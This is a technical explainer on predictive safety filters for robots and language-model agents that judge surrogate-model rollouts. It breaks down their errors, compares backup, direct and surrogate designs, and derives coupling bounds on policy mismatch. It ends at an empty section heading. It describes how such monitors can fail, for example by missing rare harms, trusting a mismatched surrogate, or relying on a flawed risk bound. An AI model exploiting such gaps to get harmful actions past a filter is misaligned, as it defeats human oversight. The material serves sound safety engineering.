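# Safety filters that judge a surrogate model's rollouts instead of the deployed policy

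## What a predictive safety filter does and where the surrogate enters

A predictive safety filter simulates what may follow from each action an AI system proposes before deciding whether to allow it. Engineers build such filters for robots, drones and vehicles, and more recently for language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as a browser, a mail account or a file store. Simulation can be slow and expensive, so many filters run it with a cheaper stand-in, called a surrogate, instead of the system whose actions will take effect. The filter's verdict is then based on what the surrogate does in simulation, and anyone who builds or assesses the filter has to work out how far that verdict holds for the real system.

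The basic terms come from control engineering and reinforcement learning. A state is everything about a system and its surroundings that affects what happens next. A drone's state includes its position, speed and nearby obstacles. An office agent's state includes the stored files, who can open each one, and the conversation so far. An action is what the system does at one step, such as a motor command or a tool call. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and the deployed policy is the one whose actions take effect in the world. Policies often involve chance, as when a language model samples its next words. A rollout is one simulated continuation from the current state, and its horizon, H, is the number of steps it covers.

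A backup policy is a fallback behaviour that the filter can start by itself when it rejects an action. For example, a drone hovers, or an agent stops and hands the task to a person. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives a strict definition. The backup policy must bring the system from the surrounding states into a known safe region within a fixed time, without breaking the safety rule on the way, and then keep it there. Stopping an office agent does not always meet this definition, because a confidential file that the agent has already made public stays public after the agent stops.

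### From a proposed action to a verdict

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, identifies three parts that safety filters of very different design share: a monitor that assesses the proposed action, an intervention scheme that changes or overrides it, and a fallback policy that informs both. In a predictive filter, these parts work in a cycle. The filter receives a proposed action, simulates one or more futures that begin with it, scores those futures for harm, and either allows the action or replaces it.

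*WAtcher*, by Shan, Ma and colleagues (November 2026), describes a robot system that runs the whole cycle. The policy first proposes a chunk, which is a short sequence of arm commands. A video model inside the policy then generates a low-resolution picture of what the cameras should show after those commands. A small separate network reads the current camera views, the generated picture, the robot's state and the commands, and produces a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score is below a set threshold, the robot executes the first commands of the chunk and the cycle repeats. Otherwise, the robot retreats a short distance, looks at the scene again and proposes a different chunk. In simulation, three rejections in a row trigger a protective stop. On new scenes of tasks from the training set, this check cut the share of trials with a hazardous event from 27.0% to 10.8% without lowering task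 success.

Other filters make smaller changes to the proposed input. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a filter that searches for the smallest change that still leaves a path to a known set of safe states. If the proposed input already leaves such a path, the filter passes it on unchanged.

A simpler guard is a classifier that judges only the present action. It needs little computation and works when the harm is visible in the action, as with a command to delete a database, but it fails when the harm comes later. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying toward an obstacle too fast to avoid it. It has broken no rule, yet no remaining action can prevent the collision. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) give another example in *DreamGuard*, a guardrail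 for language-model agents. An agent finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public sharing link. Each operation looks routine, but together they expose confidential data.

A classifier that reads the agent's whole history could still block the public link at the last step, because refusing to create a link is always possible. The drone has no last step at which refusing an action would reliably keep it safe. Prediction is necessary when the safe options run out before the harmful event becomes apparent. In other cases, it mainly gives an earlier warning.

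The components of a predictive safety filter are older than language models. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) set out the Simplex architecture, which let factories install untested control software with a simple trusted controller ready to take over. *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied it to a semiconductor process. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shielding to reinforcement learning. A shield uses a formal safety rule and a coarse model of the environment to compute in advance which actions could lead to a violation, and corrects only those. The moving forecast comes from model predictive control, which chemical plants and refineries have used since the 1980s. The controller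 plans over a short horizon, carries out the first step, measures the result, and plans again.

### Why the simulation uses a stand-in

The most faithful simulation would run the deployed policy itself, but for a language-model agent the computation grows quickly. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and before each one the filter runs 100 rollouts to the end of the task. The rollouts need 19,000 calls to the policy, while the task itself needs 20. Even much lighter checks can require a lot of computation. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, measured a guard that made a single forecast for each candidate action, with no step-by-step rollout. On digital office workflows, average use per task rose from about 135,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to about 850,000.

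A surrogate can replace the deployed policy, its environment, or both. For example, a small language model may choose the simulated agent's actions while another program simulates replies from the file store and the mail server. Some filters roll out the backup policy after the proposed action instead of simulating the deployed policy's later choices.

### Four sources of error

Suppose the office agent proposes to move a client list into a shared folder. The filter runs its rollouts, finds no harm and allows the move. It can be wrong for four reasons.

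The surrogate may act differently from the deployed policy, which is called policy mismatch. For example, the surrogate may send the folder's address to one colleague in the rollouts, while the deployed agent creates a public link in the same situation. Even if the two act alike, the simulated environment may respond differently from the real one, which is called model error. For example, the simulator may treat the folder as open only to staff when anyone with the address can read it.

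The judge that scores the rollouts may also mislabel an outcome, for example by passing a public link as ordinary sharing. The reference labels for such judgments are imperfect too. When two annotators audited 300 randomly chosen cases from the *WAtcher* data, they agreed with the recorded labels on 95.7%. Finally, the rollouts can miss a rare event. If the harmful continuation occurs in 1 of every 500 rollouts on average, a filter that runs 100 will miss it about 82% of the time.

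What follows is mainly about policy mismatch, the hardest of the four to find in published results. In *WAtcher* it cannot arise within a chunk, because the video model simulates the same commands the robot would execute. Forecasting past the proposed action requires someone or something to choose the next action, and studies often treat that choice as part of predicting the environment.

Zhao and colleagues tested seven prediction models on recorded agent trajectories, looking up to six actions ahead in office workflows and up to three in household tasks. They scored each prediction about a later step against that step's label in the recording. Safety predictions degraded substantially at longer horizons. A wrong answer at the sixth action could mean that the model predicted a different tool response or that it predicted a different action by the agent along the way, and the recording doesn't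 show which. *DreamGuard*'s training data also mixes the effects of tool responses and agent behavior. Each step before a recorded hazard gets a risk target that grows as the hazard approaches. Those targets depend on how the recorded agents behaved, so the same early steps may carry a different risk when a new agent behaves differently.

A better simulator of the file store reduces model error but not policy mismatch. An update to the deployed agent can suddenly change the mismatch, even if the file store stays the same.

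### Three kinds of guarantee

"Safe" can mean at least three things in this literature, and a filter that meets one meaning may fail another.

The strictest guarantee is that the system never enters an unsafe state. Hsu and colleagues require this to hold at every future step and for every disturbance within a stated set, where disturbances include wind, motor wear and errors in the model. If the real disturbance falls outside that set, the guarantee no longer holds. This kind of guarantee is hard to make about a language-model agent's own future actions, because a model that samples its words gives some probability to a very wide range of actions.

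A weaker guarantee allows harm with at most a stated probability, counted separately from each state in which the system might start. Writing δ for the permitted probability, the requirement is

$$P(\text{no unsafe state at any step}) \ge 1-\delta \quad \text{from every permitted starting state.}$$

The strictness of a limit on the chance of harm depends on the period it covers as much as on the percentage. A limit of 1% per step allows an 18% chance of harm over a task of 20 independent steps. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), a shielding method for reinforcement learning, deals with this by dividing one overall allowance among the steps. If a 1% allowance for a 20-step task is divided equally, each step gets 0.05%.

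The weakest of the three only limits the average rate of harm. Much of safe reinforcement learning takes this approach, training a policy to keep an expected cost, such as the expected number of violations, under a threshold. Wabersich and Zeilinger call such notions less strict than their own requirement, which covers all time steps jointly. An average can hide a high risk to a few people. Suppose an office agent handles 1,000 tasks, of which 990 carry no risk and 10 each carry a 60% chance of leaking a client's confidential files. The average leak rate is 0.6%, which is under a limit of 1%.

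The appropriate guarantee depends on the stakes. Hsu and colleagues accept a probabilistic guarantee for a robot vacuum cleaner, where rare mishaps may be tolerable, but warn against relying on one for self-driving cars. Many dangerous events on the road are unlikely because they are extreme, so a statistical assessment can miss the cases that matter most.

### An office agent with a 1% limit

The following example uses the middle guarantee, a limit on the probability of harm that must hold from each starting state. An office agent has access to a company's files and mail and acts for H = 20 steps. Harm means that a confidential file becomes readable outside the company at any point in those steps, and its probability must stay below 1%. For simplicity, the filter checks only once, when the agent proposes its first action. It runs rollouts with a surrogate, and the judge marks 0.2% of them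 as harmful. This leaves a margin of 0.8 percentage points for all the error in the forecast.

The four sources of error divide that space exactly. Let $\hat p$ be the 0.2% that the filter observed and $p$ the real probability that the deployed agent does harm. Three further quantities lie between them:

- $p_1$ is the share of rollouts that the judge would mark as harmful if the filter could run infinitely many.
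- $p_2$ is the share of those rollouts that really are harmful.
- $p_3$ is the probability of harm if the surrogate acted in the real environment.

Then

$$p-\hat p = (p_1-\hat p) + (p_2-p_1) + (p_3-p_2) + (p-p_3).$$

The bracketed terms are, in order, the errors from sampling, the judge, the simulated environment and policy mismatch. Some of these errors may be negative. For instance, a judge that overestimates danger makes the filter's risk estimate too high, which can hide another error that makes it too low. A designer can rely on this offset only after measuring it.

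Sampling error alone can use up nearly all of the margin. If the 0.2% comes from one harmful rollout in 500, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true share $p_1$ is about 0.95%. With 20 harmful rollouts in 10,000, the limit falls to about 0.29%. If the judge also misses one harmful rollout in five and raises no false alarms, the limit rises to 0.36%, which leaves about 0.64 points for model error and policy mismatch together.

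The same subtraction sets the filter's threshold. If a designer can show that the total error stays under 0.8 percentage points, the filter can allow any action for which the surrogate predicts a risk of at most 0.2%, and the real risk will stay below 1%. Those 0.8 points are the margin, the amount by which the filter's test is stricter than the real requirement. Because of this margin, the filter will also block actions with a true risk of 0.5% whenever the surrogate predicts that risk correctly. If the best available bound on the error is one percentage point, the filter cannot certify any action, even one for which the surrogate predicts no harm.

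## Choosing whose future to simulate

Each rollout begins with the proposed action, and a policy then chooses the remaining actions. That policy can be the backup policy, the deployed policy, or a surrogate of the deployed policy. The choice determines whether policy mismatch contributes to the error and changes what a safe rollout proves.

The backup design simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy. It has no policy mismatch, because the deployed policy has already proposed the first action and the filter can carry out the later ones by starting the backup. A safe rollout therefore shows that the backup could still keep the system safe after this action. Usually the backup isn't needed, so the deployed policy continues and the filter repeats the test on the next proposal. Errors from sampling, the judge and the simulated environment remain.

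The direct design simulates the deployed policy's later actions. Policy mismatch is again zero if the simulated copy has the same weights, instructions and sampling settings as the deployed one, but simulating it takes as much compute as running the deployed policy. The risk estimates also hold for only one policy, so they must be redone after every update. Rollouts can also exaggerate the danger if they ignore that the filter will block some of the later actions.

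The surrogate design replaces the deployed policy with something cheaper, which brings policy mismatch into the error.

The backup design also needs a shorter forecast, because its rollouts can end once the system reaches a region where the backup can keep it safe indefinitely. The other two designs have to simulate the task for as long as it could lead to harm.

### Two cases where the designs disagree

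The office agent, whose backup is to stop, proposes to move a client list into a workspace folder that only staff can open. In the backup design, the filter simulates the agent moving the file and then stopping. The list stays inside the company, so the filter allows the move. In the surrogate design, the filter runs 1,000 rollouts, and in 30 of them the surrogate then creates a public link to the folder. The predicted risk is 3%, far above the 0.2% threshold, so the filter blocks the move.

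The surrogate's warning may be accurate, but the backup design can safely wait. If the agent later proposes the public link, the first step of the rollout exposes the file, and the filter blocks the action then. This works only if the filter checks every action. The simplified filter from the earlier example checks only once, at the start, so it could not use the backup design because it could never start the backup.

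The reverse can happen with a drone whose backup is to brake and hover. The proposed action would leave the drone 12 metres from a wall and flying toward it at 10 metres per second. The drone can brake at up to 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres to stop. The backup rollout hits the wall, so the backup design blocks the action. The surrogate design allows it, because the surrogate turns into a side corridor and misses the wall in every rollout. If the deployed policy also turns, the backup design has blocked a harmless action, but if it flies straight on, the drone crashes, because braking at the next step is too late.

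### The stored plan in a predictive safety filter

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove their filter safe by showing that it always has a usable plan in store. Their simplest version assumes an exact model of the system. At each step, the filter looks for N inputs, $u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}$, that solve

$$\min \|u_{\text{proposed}}-u_0\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_N\in\mathcal S,$$

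with every state $x_i$ and input $u_i$ inside its limits. Here $f$ is the model and $\mathcal S$ is the terminal safe set, a set of states from which a known controller can keep the system within its limits forever. For a pendulum, it could consist of states in which the pendulum hangs almost still. The argument then goes step by step:

1. The filter finds a plan of N inputs that ends in the terminal safe set. It applies the first input and stores the other N − 1.
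2. Because the model is exact, the system arrives at the state that the plan predicted. From there, the stored inputs still lead to the terminal set without breaking a limit.
3. The deployed policy proposes a new input. The filter looks for a fresh N-step plan that begins as close to this input as possible. If it finds one, the cycle starts again.
4. If no N-step plan exists, the filter solves the same problem with N − 1 steps. The stored inputs are one solution, so a solution must exist. If the longer search keeps failing, the filter shortens the plan again at each step until the system is in the terminal set, where the known controller takes over.

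Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility, meaning that a safe plan at one step guarantees a safe plan at the next. The argument holds wherever the proposals come from, and Wabersich and Zeilinger note that the filter could equally supervise a human driver.

The shortened plans in step 4 are necessary because the system may leave the terminal set after entering it. In the paper's pendulum example, the terminal set contains angles within 30 degrees of the bottom and speeds up to 30 degrees per second, and the terminal controller applies no torque. A pendulum at 30 degrees that is still moving outward will swing out of this set, although it stays far from the actual limits of −90 and 190 degrees. A plan extended by one step could therefore end outside the terminal set.

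If the model is imperfect, the system does not arrive exactly where the plan predicted, and the stored inputs may no longer work. To leave room for correction, the full version of the filter tightens the limits progressively along the plan, which makes space for a tube of possible paths around it. The filter also plans only through states where the estimated model error is small. The proof also requires the system to be controllable enough for feedback to shrink any deviation from the plan at a steady rate. Under these conditions, if the filter finds a plan at the first step, the system stays within its limits at all steps with a probability the designer chooses.

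Wabersich and Zeilinger tested this on a simulated pendulum, with that probability set to 95% and plans covering one second. A learning algorithm had 120 episodes to find a way to swing the pendulum upright without letting it tip over. Without the filter, the algorithm repeatedly broke the limits. With a filter based on only 10 measurements near the bottom position, it moved cautiously. With about 18,000 measurements from the first experiment, the filter allowed a full swing-up. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the amount of tightening by experiment, using systems sampled from the learned model, because the exact constants in the proof can be difficult to compute.

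### Model predictive shielding and its dynamic version

Model predictive shielding, introduced by Osbert Bastani, uses a fixed backup policy instead of searching for a plan. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues explain and extend the method in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They call a state recoverable if the backup policy, started there, brings the system safely to a resting point within N steps. For a robot among obstacles, the backup policy might be to brake until it stops.

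Suppose the current state is recoverable. The filter simulates the proposed action for one step, then simulates the backup from the resulting state. If that state is also recoverable, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the backup acts, and because the current state is recoverable, the backup leads to another recoverable state. The system therefore stays in recoverable states whatever the learned policy does. As in the simplest predictive safety filter, this proof requires an exact, deterministic model.

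This method's weakness is that the backup has no information about the task. Banerjee and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach a goal surrounded by rotating walls with small openings. When a robot tried to pass through an opening and the filter intervened, the backup pushed it back outside. In the hardest of these environments, most robots trained this way never got past the first wall.

Dynamic model predictive shielding makes the interventions more useful. When the filter rejects an action, a planner searches for a sequence of up to five actions that makes progress on the task while passing only through recoverable states. It scores each plan by adding the reward along the way to the learned policy's value estimate for what comes afterwards. The robot takes the first action of the best plan. If the planner finds no such plan, the original backup acts, so the safety argument does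 not change.

Banerjee and colleagues also define recovery regret as the expected loss of reward from taking a recovery action instead of the best available one. They show that, with enough computation, this regret shrinks at least as fast as $\gamma^n$, where $n$ is the planning depth and $\gamma < 1$ is the factor by which the task discounts rewards at each later step.

With the dynamic version, the reported results for the eight tasks with moving obstacles average about 21 interventions per episode, compared with 90 for the original method. In the hardest task, with a robot that could accelerate in any direction, interventions fell from 240 to 24 per episode, and the average return (the total reward in an episode) rose from −0.9 to 13.0. Whenever the filter intervened, planning took 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised code, which would be too slow for many robots.

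### RECREG: a risk budget for uncertain environments

If an environment has chance events, even a good backup sometimes fails. RECREG, the shielding method by Goodall and Belardinelli, extends the backup design to such environments. Let $r(a)$ be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the system takes action $a$ now and the backup chooses every action after that. At step $t$, the filter allows $a$ only if $r(a)<\epsilon_t$. The limits $\epsilon_t$ are the shares of the overall risk allowance $\epsilon$ described earlier (0.05% at each of the office agent's 20 steps), so they add up to at most $\epsilon$.

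Theorem 1 of the paper guarantees that the filtered system stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε from every starting state where the backup's own risk is below ε. The proof requires no assumptions about the task policy (the one trained to do the job), so the result holds for any such policy, including one still learning.

However, the constant in the theorem is too small. To see why, sort the possible failures by the last action that the filter allowed before them. A failure whose last allowed action came at step t has probability below $\epsilon_t$. But the system can also fail before the filter has allowed anything, while the backup is running from the start. Writing $b_0$ for the backup's risk from the starting state, the total is

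$$P(\text{harm}) \le b_0+\sum_t \epsilon_t .$$

Under Theorem 1, $b_0$ can be arbitrarily close to ε, so the total can approach 2ε. The proof in the appendix counts the backup's initial risk only if the task policy never acts.

A small example shows that the missing term matters. Suppose ε is 1%, split evenly over 20 steps at 0.05% each, and the backup has a 0.9% chance of failing at its first action and no risk after that. The filter rejects the first proposal, so the backup acts. The filter then allows 19 actions, each with a 0.049% chance of harm. Every condition of the theorem holds, but the total risk is about 1.8%. A designer can fix this by requiring $b_0+\sum_t\epsilon_t\le\epsilon$.

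*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids the problem in a related method for robots by starting every episode in an invariant set, a set of states that the backup never leaves under any permitted disturbance. The backup's initial risk is then zero, so the bound of ε holds.

#### How accurate the simulated environment must be

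The risk $r(a)$ comes from a simulation, so model error can still affect it. RECREG's Proposition 3 shows how the filter can allow for this error under two assumptions. The first is that whenever an action is too risky, the excess risk already shows within $H^*$ steps. The second is that, for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within $\epsilon'/H^*$ of the real one in total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions assign to the same event. The error in the simulated risk over $H^*$ steps then stays below $\epsilon'$, and the filter can compensate by testing against $\epsilon_t-\epsilon'$ instead of $\epsilon_t$.

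For the office agent, suppose the designer reserves half of each step's 0.05% for model error and the backup needs five steps. The simulator's error can then be at most 0.005% at each step, or 1 in 20,000. A simulator of file permissions might meet that standard, since permissions follow fixed rules, but a simulator of how colleagues reply to an email almost certainly would not.

Estimating such small risks by sampling also takes a lot of computation. To show with 99% confidence that a risk is below 0.05%, a filter needs about 9,200 independent rollouts without a failure, and it has to repeat this for every proposed action. Goodall and Belardinelli's robot method avoids sampling. It uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach an uncertainty to each prediction, and calculates directly how that uncertainty spreads along the backup's path.

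#### What the experiments found

Goodall and Belardinelli first tested RECREG in small environments such as grid worlds and a simplified Pacman, with required safety probabilities between 95% and 99%. When the filter was given the environment's exact probabilities, it met the requirement in three of four environments and fell short in the fourth by less than the measurement error (95.1% against a required 96%).

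The versions that had to learn about the environment did worse. One estimated the transition probabilities and the other learned the risk directly. Each met the requirement on average in five of nine environments, and all the failures were where the requirement was 99%. In Pacman, the version that learned the risk directly was safe in only 89% of episodes. The version with estimated probabilities reached 98% but earned an average return of 0.06, compared with 0.91. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a filter was safe in 40% of episodes and earned 0.99.

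Larger experiments used camera-like images and a neural network that learned to predict the environment. For each proposed action, the filter ran 512 rollouts of 30 or 50 steps with a learned backup policy. In three robot navigation tasks, the filter cut the violation rate by about 89% to 96% compared with an unfiltered agent, while the average return fell by 22% to 62%. In the Atari game Seaquest, the filtered agent had fewer violations and scored higher.

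These larger results do not test Theorem 1, because the filter allowed a 1% risk at every step and episodes lasted between 1,000 and 27,000 steps. The allowances add up to far more than 100%, so the theorem gives no bound. In the navigation tasks, RECREG performed almost the same as approximate model-based shielding, an earlier method by the same authors that simulates the task policy. Removing policy mismatch from the proof did not clearly improve measured safety there.

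### What the filter costs in performance

A backup design blocks every action from which its backup cannot recover, even when some other response would have worked. The worse the backup, the more of these recoverable actions the filter blocks. Goodall and Belardinelli's robot method produced an extreme case on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for staying upright and for moving forward. Their backup could balance the robot only near one posture. The filter intervened at every step of the 1,000-step episodes, which kept the robot from falling but left the learned policy with no control over it.

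A perfect filter removes this drawback. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines a perfect filter by the largest possible safe set, which contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure with certainty. The filter changes an action only if that action could take the system out of this set.

Their theorem concerns a policy trained with the filter in place but given no information about it. The learning algorithm treats the filter as part of the environment. The filter leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, so the filtered environment allows the same behaviour as the original restricted to safe actions, and the best achievable return is the same in both. If the algorithm comes within some distance of the best return in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together come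 within the same distance of the best safe return in the original.

This separates safety from performance, so one team can build the filter while another trains policies for any number of tasks without adding safety terms to their objectives. On the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, Oh and colleagues saw no violations during training, and the trained policies performed as well as or better than unfiltered ones.

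The theorem applies only if the policy trains and runs with the same filter and the filter recognises every safe action. It therefore does not cover a policy trained without a filter and then placed behind one, which may keep proposing unsafe actions and triggering overrides. A filter that relies on a single backup usually recognises only some of the safe actions, and the policy loses whatever it could have gained from the rest.

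### When stopping is the only backup

For a language-model agent, the obvious backup policy is to stop and hand the task to a person. Under the strict test, a backup policy must reach a safe region without causing harm on the way, and then remain there. Whether stopping passes this test depends on the state in which the agent stops.

Moving a file into an internal folder passes this test. If the agent stops after the move, the file stays there and only staff can read it.

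Sending an email is harder to assess, because stopping does not bring the email back. If the email contains the client list, the harm occurs as soon as it arrives, so the rollout shows it at the first step and the filter can block the email. Delayed harm is harder to detect. Suppose the agent emails a supplier to cancel an order, and a factory runs out of parts two weeks later. A rollout that ends when the agent stops will miss the shortage, so the simulation has to continue with what the supplier and the factory do next. A second email withdrawing the cancellation might prevent the shortage, but only if the supplier reads it in time and agrees. The filter controls neither, so it cannot count on the second email as a backup.

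Stopping a database migration partway can cause harm. Suppose an agent moves customer accounts to a new system in six steps, customers cannot log in from the end of step 2 until the end of step 5, and the safety rule forbids an outage of more than an hour. If the agent stops after step 3, customers stay locked out until a person finishes the job, which may take all day. A filter whose only backup is stopping will therefore always block step 2, so the agent can never complete a migration. If a surrogate finishes the migration quickly in every rollout, the filter would allow step 2, but that verdict is sound only if the deployed agent also finishes quickly.

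A better backup would restore the old system from a saved copy. Someone has to check that restoring works from each intermediate state and takes less than an hour. The filter must also block any action that would destroy the saved copy while the migration still depends on it.

Engineers can create backups of this kind by changing the agent's tools. For example, a mail server can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes so that the filter can cancel them, and an agent can edit a copy of a database before anyone replaces the original. Some useful actions, such as sending a customer a binding offer, will still have no backup. A filter that allows these actions has to estimate what will happen as the agent itself continues to act. If it uses a surrogate for that estimate, it needs a bound on policy mismatch.

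## How one-step mismatch grows over the horizon

If the surrogate and the deployed policy choose almost the same actions in every state, their probabilities of causing harm over a whole task are also close. But each additional step gives them another chance to diverge, so the bound on the difference between these probabilities grows in proportion to the horizon H.

### Comparing two policies at one step

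The proof measures differences with total variation distance, which RECREG applied to model error. In symbols, for two distributions P and Q, it is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A |P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|,$$

where A is any event and x any single outcome. Suppose that in some state the surrogate saves a client list to an internal folder with probability 99% and asks a colleague for help with probability 1%. The deployed agent saves the list with probability 97%, asks for help with probability 1%, and creates a public link with probability 2%. The distance between them is 0.02.

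The distance between two policies can be zero even if they often choose differently when each acts once. For example, two identical policies that pick at random between two folders will pick different folders half the time.

Differences in wording can make the measured mismatch too large. Two agents may send the same file to the same colleague with different covering notes, and if every wording counts as a separate action, the distance between the agents is close to 1. A designer can group actions by their effect instead, but this is sound only if the wording doesn't influence later events, and a colleague may well reply differently to a different note.

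### The coupling proof

A maximal coupling draws from two distributions P and Q so that the outcomes match as often as possible. At each outcome x, the distributions share the smaller of P(x) and Q(x), and these shared parts add up to 1 − TV(P,Q). With that probability, we draw one outcome from the shared part and use it for both. Otherwise, we draw the two outcomes separately from what is left of P and Q. The first outcome still has distribution P and the second has distribution Q, and the two match with probability 1 − TV(P,Q).

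Now suppose that in every state the surrogate and the deployed policy are at most *a* apart, and that after every action the simulated and real environments are at most *b* apart. Imagine the simulation and the real system running side by side:

1. Both start in the same state, with the same history.
2. Each policy draws an action. With coupled draws, the actions match with probability at least 1 − a.
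3. If the actions match, each environment draws the next state. These match with probability at least 1 − b.
4. The two runs therefore separate at any given step with probability at most a + b, and at some point in H steps with probability at most H(a + b).
5. If they never separate, they pass through identical states, so either both runs contain harm or neither does.

The two probabilities of harm can differ only by the chance that the runs separate. In the earlier breakdown of errors, $p$ was the real probability of harm and $p_2$ the probability of harm in simulation, before any error from sampling or the judge. So

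$$|p-p_2|\;\le\;1-\big[(1-a)(1-b)\big]^H\;\le\;H(a+b).$$

Policy mismatch contributes at most Ha of this, and model error at most Hb.

The proof still works if the limits *a* and *b* hold only on average over the states that the deployed agent reaches at each step, rather than in every state. A situation that arises in one task out of 10,000 and lasts for one step therefore adds at most 0.0001 to the error, even if the two policies disagree completely in it.

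### What the office agent's margin allows

The office agent had a margin of 0.8 percentage points and a horizon of 20 steps. Even with a perfect simulator, a perfect judge and unlimited rollouts, the mismatch per step can be at most 0.008/20 = 0.0004. The surrogate and the deployed agent may differ on only one step in 2,500. (The surrogate chooses just 19 of the 20 actions, since the agent has already proposed the first, but this raises the limit only to 0.00042.)

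With 10,000 rollouts and a judge that misses one harmful rollout in five, 0.64 percentage points remained for model error and policy mismatch together. If the designer splits this allowance equally, each can occur on at most one step in 6,250. If the surrogate differs from the agent on even 1% of steps, the bound allows an error of up to 19 percentage points, far too much for a 1% limit.

### The same bound in reinforcement-learning theory

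In reinforcement learning, the environment's half of this bound is called the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved it for a learning algorithm that builds a model of an unknown environment as it explores. Suppose the environment has N states and no policy can earn more than G over T steps. In their version, the model predicts any policy's T-step return to within ε if every transition probability and payoff is accurate to about $(\varepsilon/(NTG))^2$. Coupling gives a weaker requirement for the transition probabilities. If each is off by at most α, the one-step total variation distance is at most Nα/2, so an accuracy of about $\varepsilon/(NTG)$ is enough.

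*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the exact worst case from the overlap between the real and simulated state distributions. If the models differ by at most $b$ per step, the overlap after $t$ steps is at least $(1-b)^t$. The usual linear bound is a first-order approximation to this. With a 5% difference per step over 20 steps, the exact formula limits the error to 64%, while the linear bound gives 100%. With a 0.04% difference per step, the exact formula gives 0.797% and the linear bound gives 0.8%, so the linear bound is accurate enough for a filter with a 1% limit.

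The policy's half follows from the performance difference lemma, which goes back to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. They needed to know how far a learning algorithm could safely change its policy in one update. For the probability of harm, let π be the deployed policy, $\hat\pi$ the surrogate, and $r_t(s,a)$ the risk of taking action *a* in state *s* at step t and letting the surrogate act from then on. If both policies run in the real environment, their probabilities of harm, $p$ and $p_3$, differ by exactly

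$$p-p_3=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb E\Big[\sum_a \big(\pi(a\mid s_t)-\hat\pi(a\mid s_t)\big)\,r_t(s_t,a)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the state that the deployed policy reaches at step t. To see why, start with a run in which the surrogate chooses every action, and hand control to the deployed policy one step at a time, beginning with the first step. Each handover changes the risk by one term of the sum.

This is an equation, so it keeps information that the coupling bound discards. A difference between the policies matters only to the extent that the risk depends on which action they choose. In a University of Washington lecture, Jamieson writes the simulation lemma as a similar equation that multiplies each step's model error by the value of the states that follow. A filter that replaces both the policy and the environment needs a version in which both differ. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning*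 list this version as the most general of three.

### When a new policy makes the simulator worse

So far *a* and *b* have been separate quantities. In practice a change of policy can increase both, because a learned simulator is most accurate in situations like those in its training data, and a new policy may lead the system elsewhere. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, studied this for an algorithm that trains a policy inside a learned model. Let $\epsilon_m$ be the model's error on data from the old policy and $\epsilon_\pi$ the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies. Write $K=1/(1-\gamma)$, where γ is the discount factor, and $r_{\max}$ for the largest reward per step. The new policy's real return can then fall short of its simulated return by at most

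$$2K\,r_{\max}\big[\gamma K(\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi)+2\epsilon_\pi\big].$$

$\epsilon_\pi$ measures how much the policy has changed since the model's training data was collected. It does not measure mismatch between a surrogate and a deployed policy, because the same new policy runs in the model and in reality.

The bound on lost reward grows with the square of K, which plays the role of the horizon, because an early error can reduce reward at every later step. Harm counts at most once per task, so the bound on its probability grows only linearly with K.

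Janner and colleagues call their bound overly pessimistic. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and both errors at 1%, it allows a shortfall of 598, although no return can exceed 100. They therefore measured how model error changes with the policy by training a model on one policy's data and testing it, without retraining, on policies from later in training. The error rose as the policies moved further from the original one, but more slowly when the model had more data. When the measured rate of increase replaces the worst case, the analysis supports short rollouts that start from real states. Predictive safety filters already use their models this way.

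### When the bound is tight and when it is loose

The bound H(a + b) is nearly exact when every difference leads to permanent harm. Suppose the surrogate never creates a public link and the deployed agent creates one with probability 0.0004 at each step. Over 20 steps, the surrogate's risk is zero and the agent's is 0.797%, just under the bound of 0.8%. Lobel and Parr use the same structure to prove that their bound cannot be improved. In their example, the real system stays in a good state forever, while the model has a small probability at each step of entering a bad state that it never leaves.

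The coupling bound is loose when mistakes can be corrected. Suppose the two policies differ on 1% of steps over a 20-step horizon, but only because the deployed agent sometimes saves a file to the wrong internal folder. Someone usually moves the file back, and the mistake raises the chance of a leak by at most two percentage points. The coupling bound still allows an error of 20 points because it assumes the worst once the runs diverge. The performance difference lemma limits the error to 20 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.004, or 0.4 points.

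To use this smaller figure, a designer has to justify the two percentage points. The lemma helps because $r_t(s,a)$ is the risk when the *surrogate* continues, which the filter can estimate by simulation if the simulator is accurate. But the states must come from runs of the deployed agent. If the surrogate never puts a file in the wrong folder, its own rollouts can't show what happens after that mistake.

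### Approximate model-based shielding

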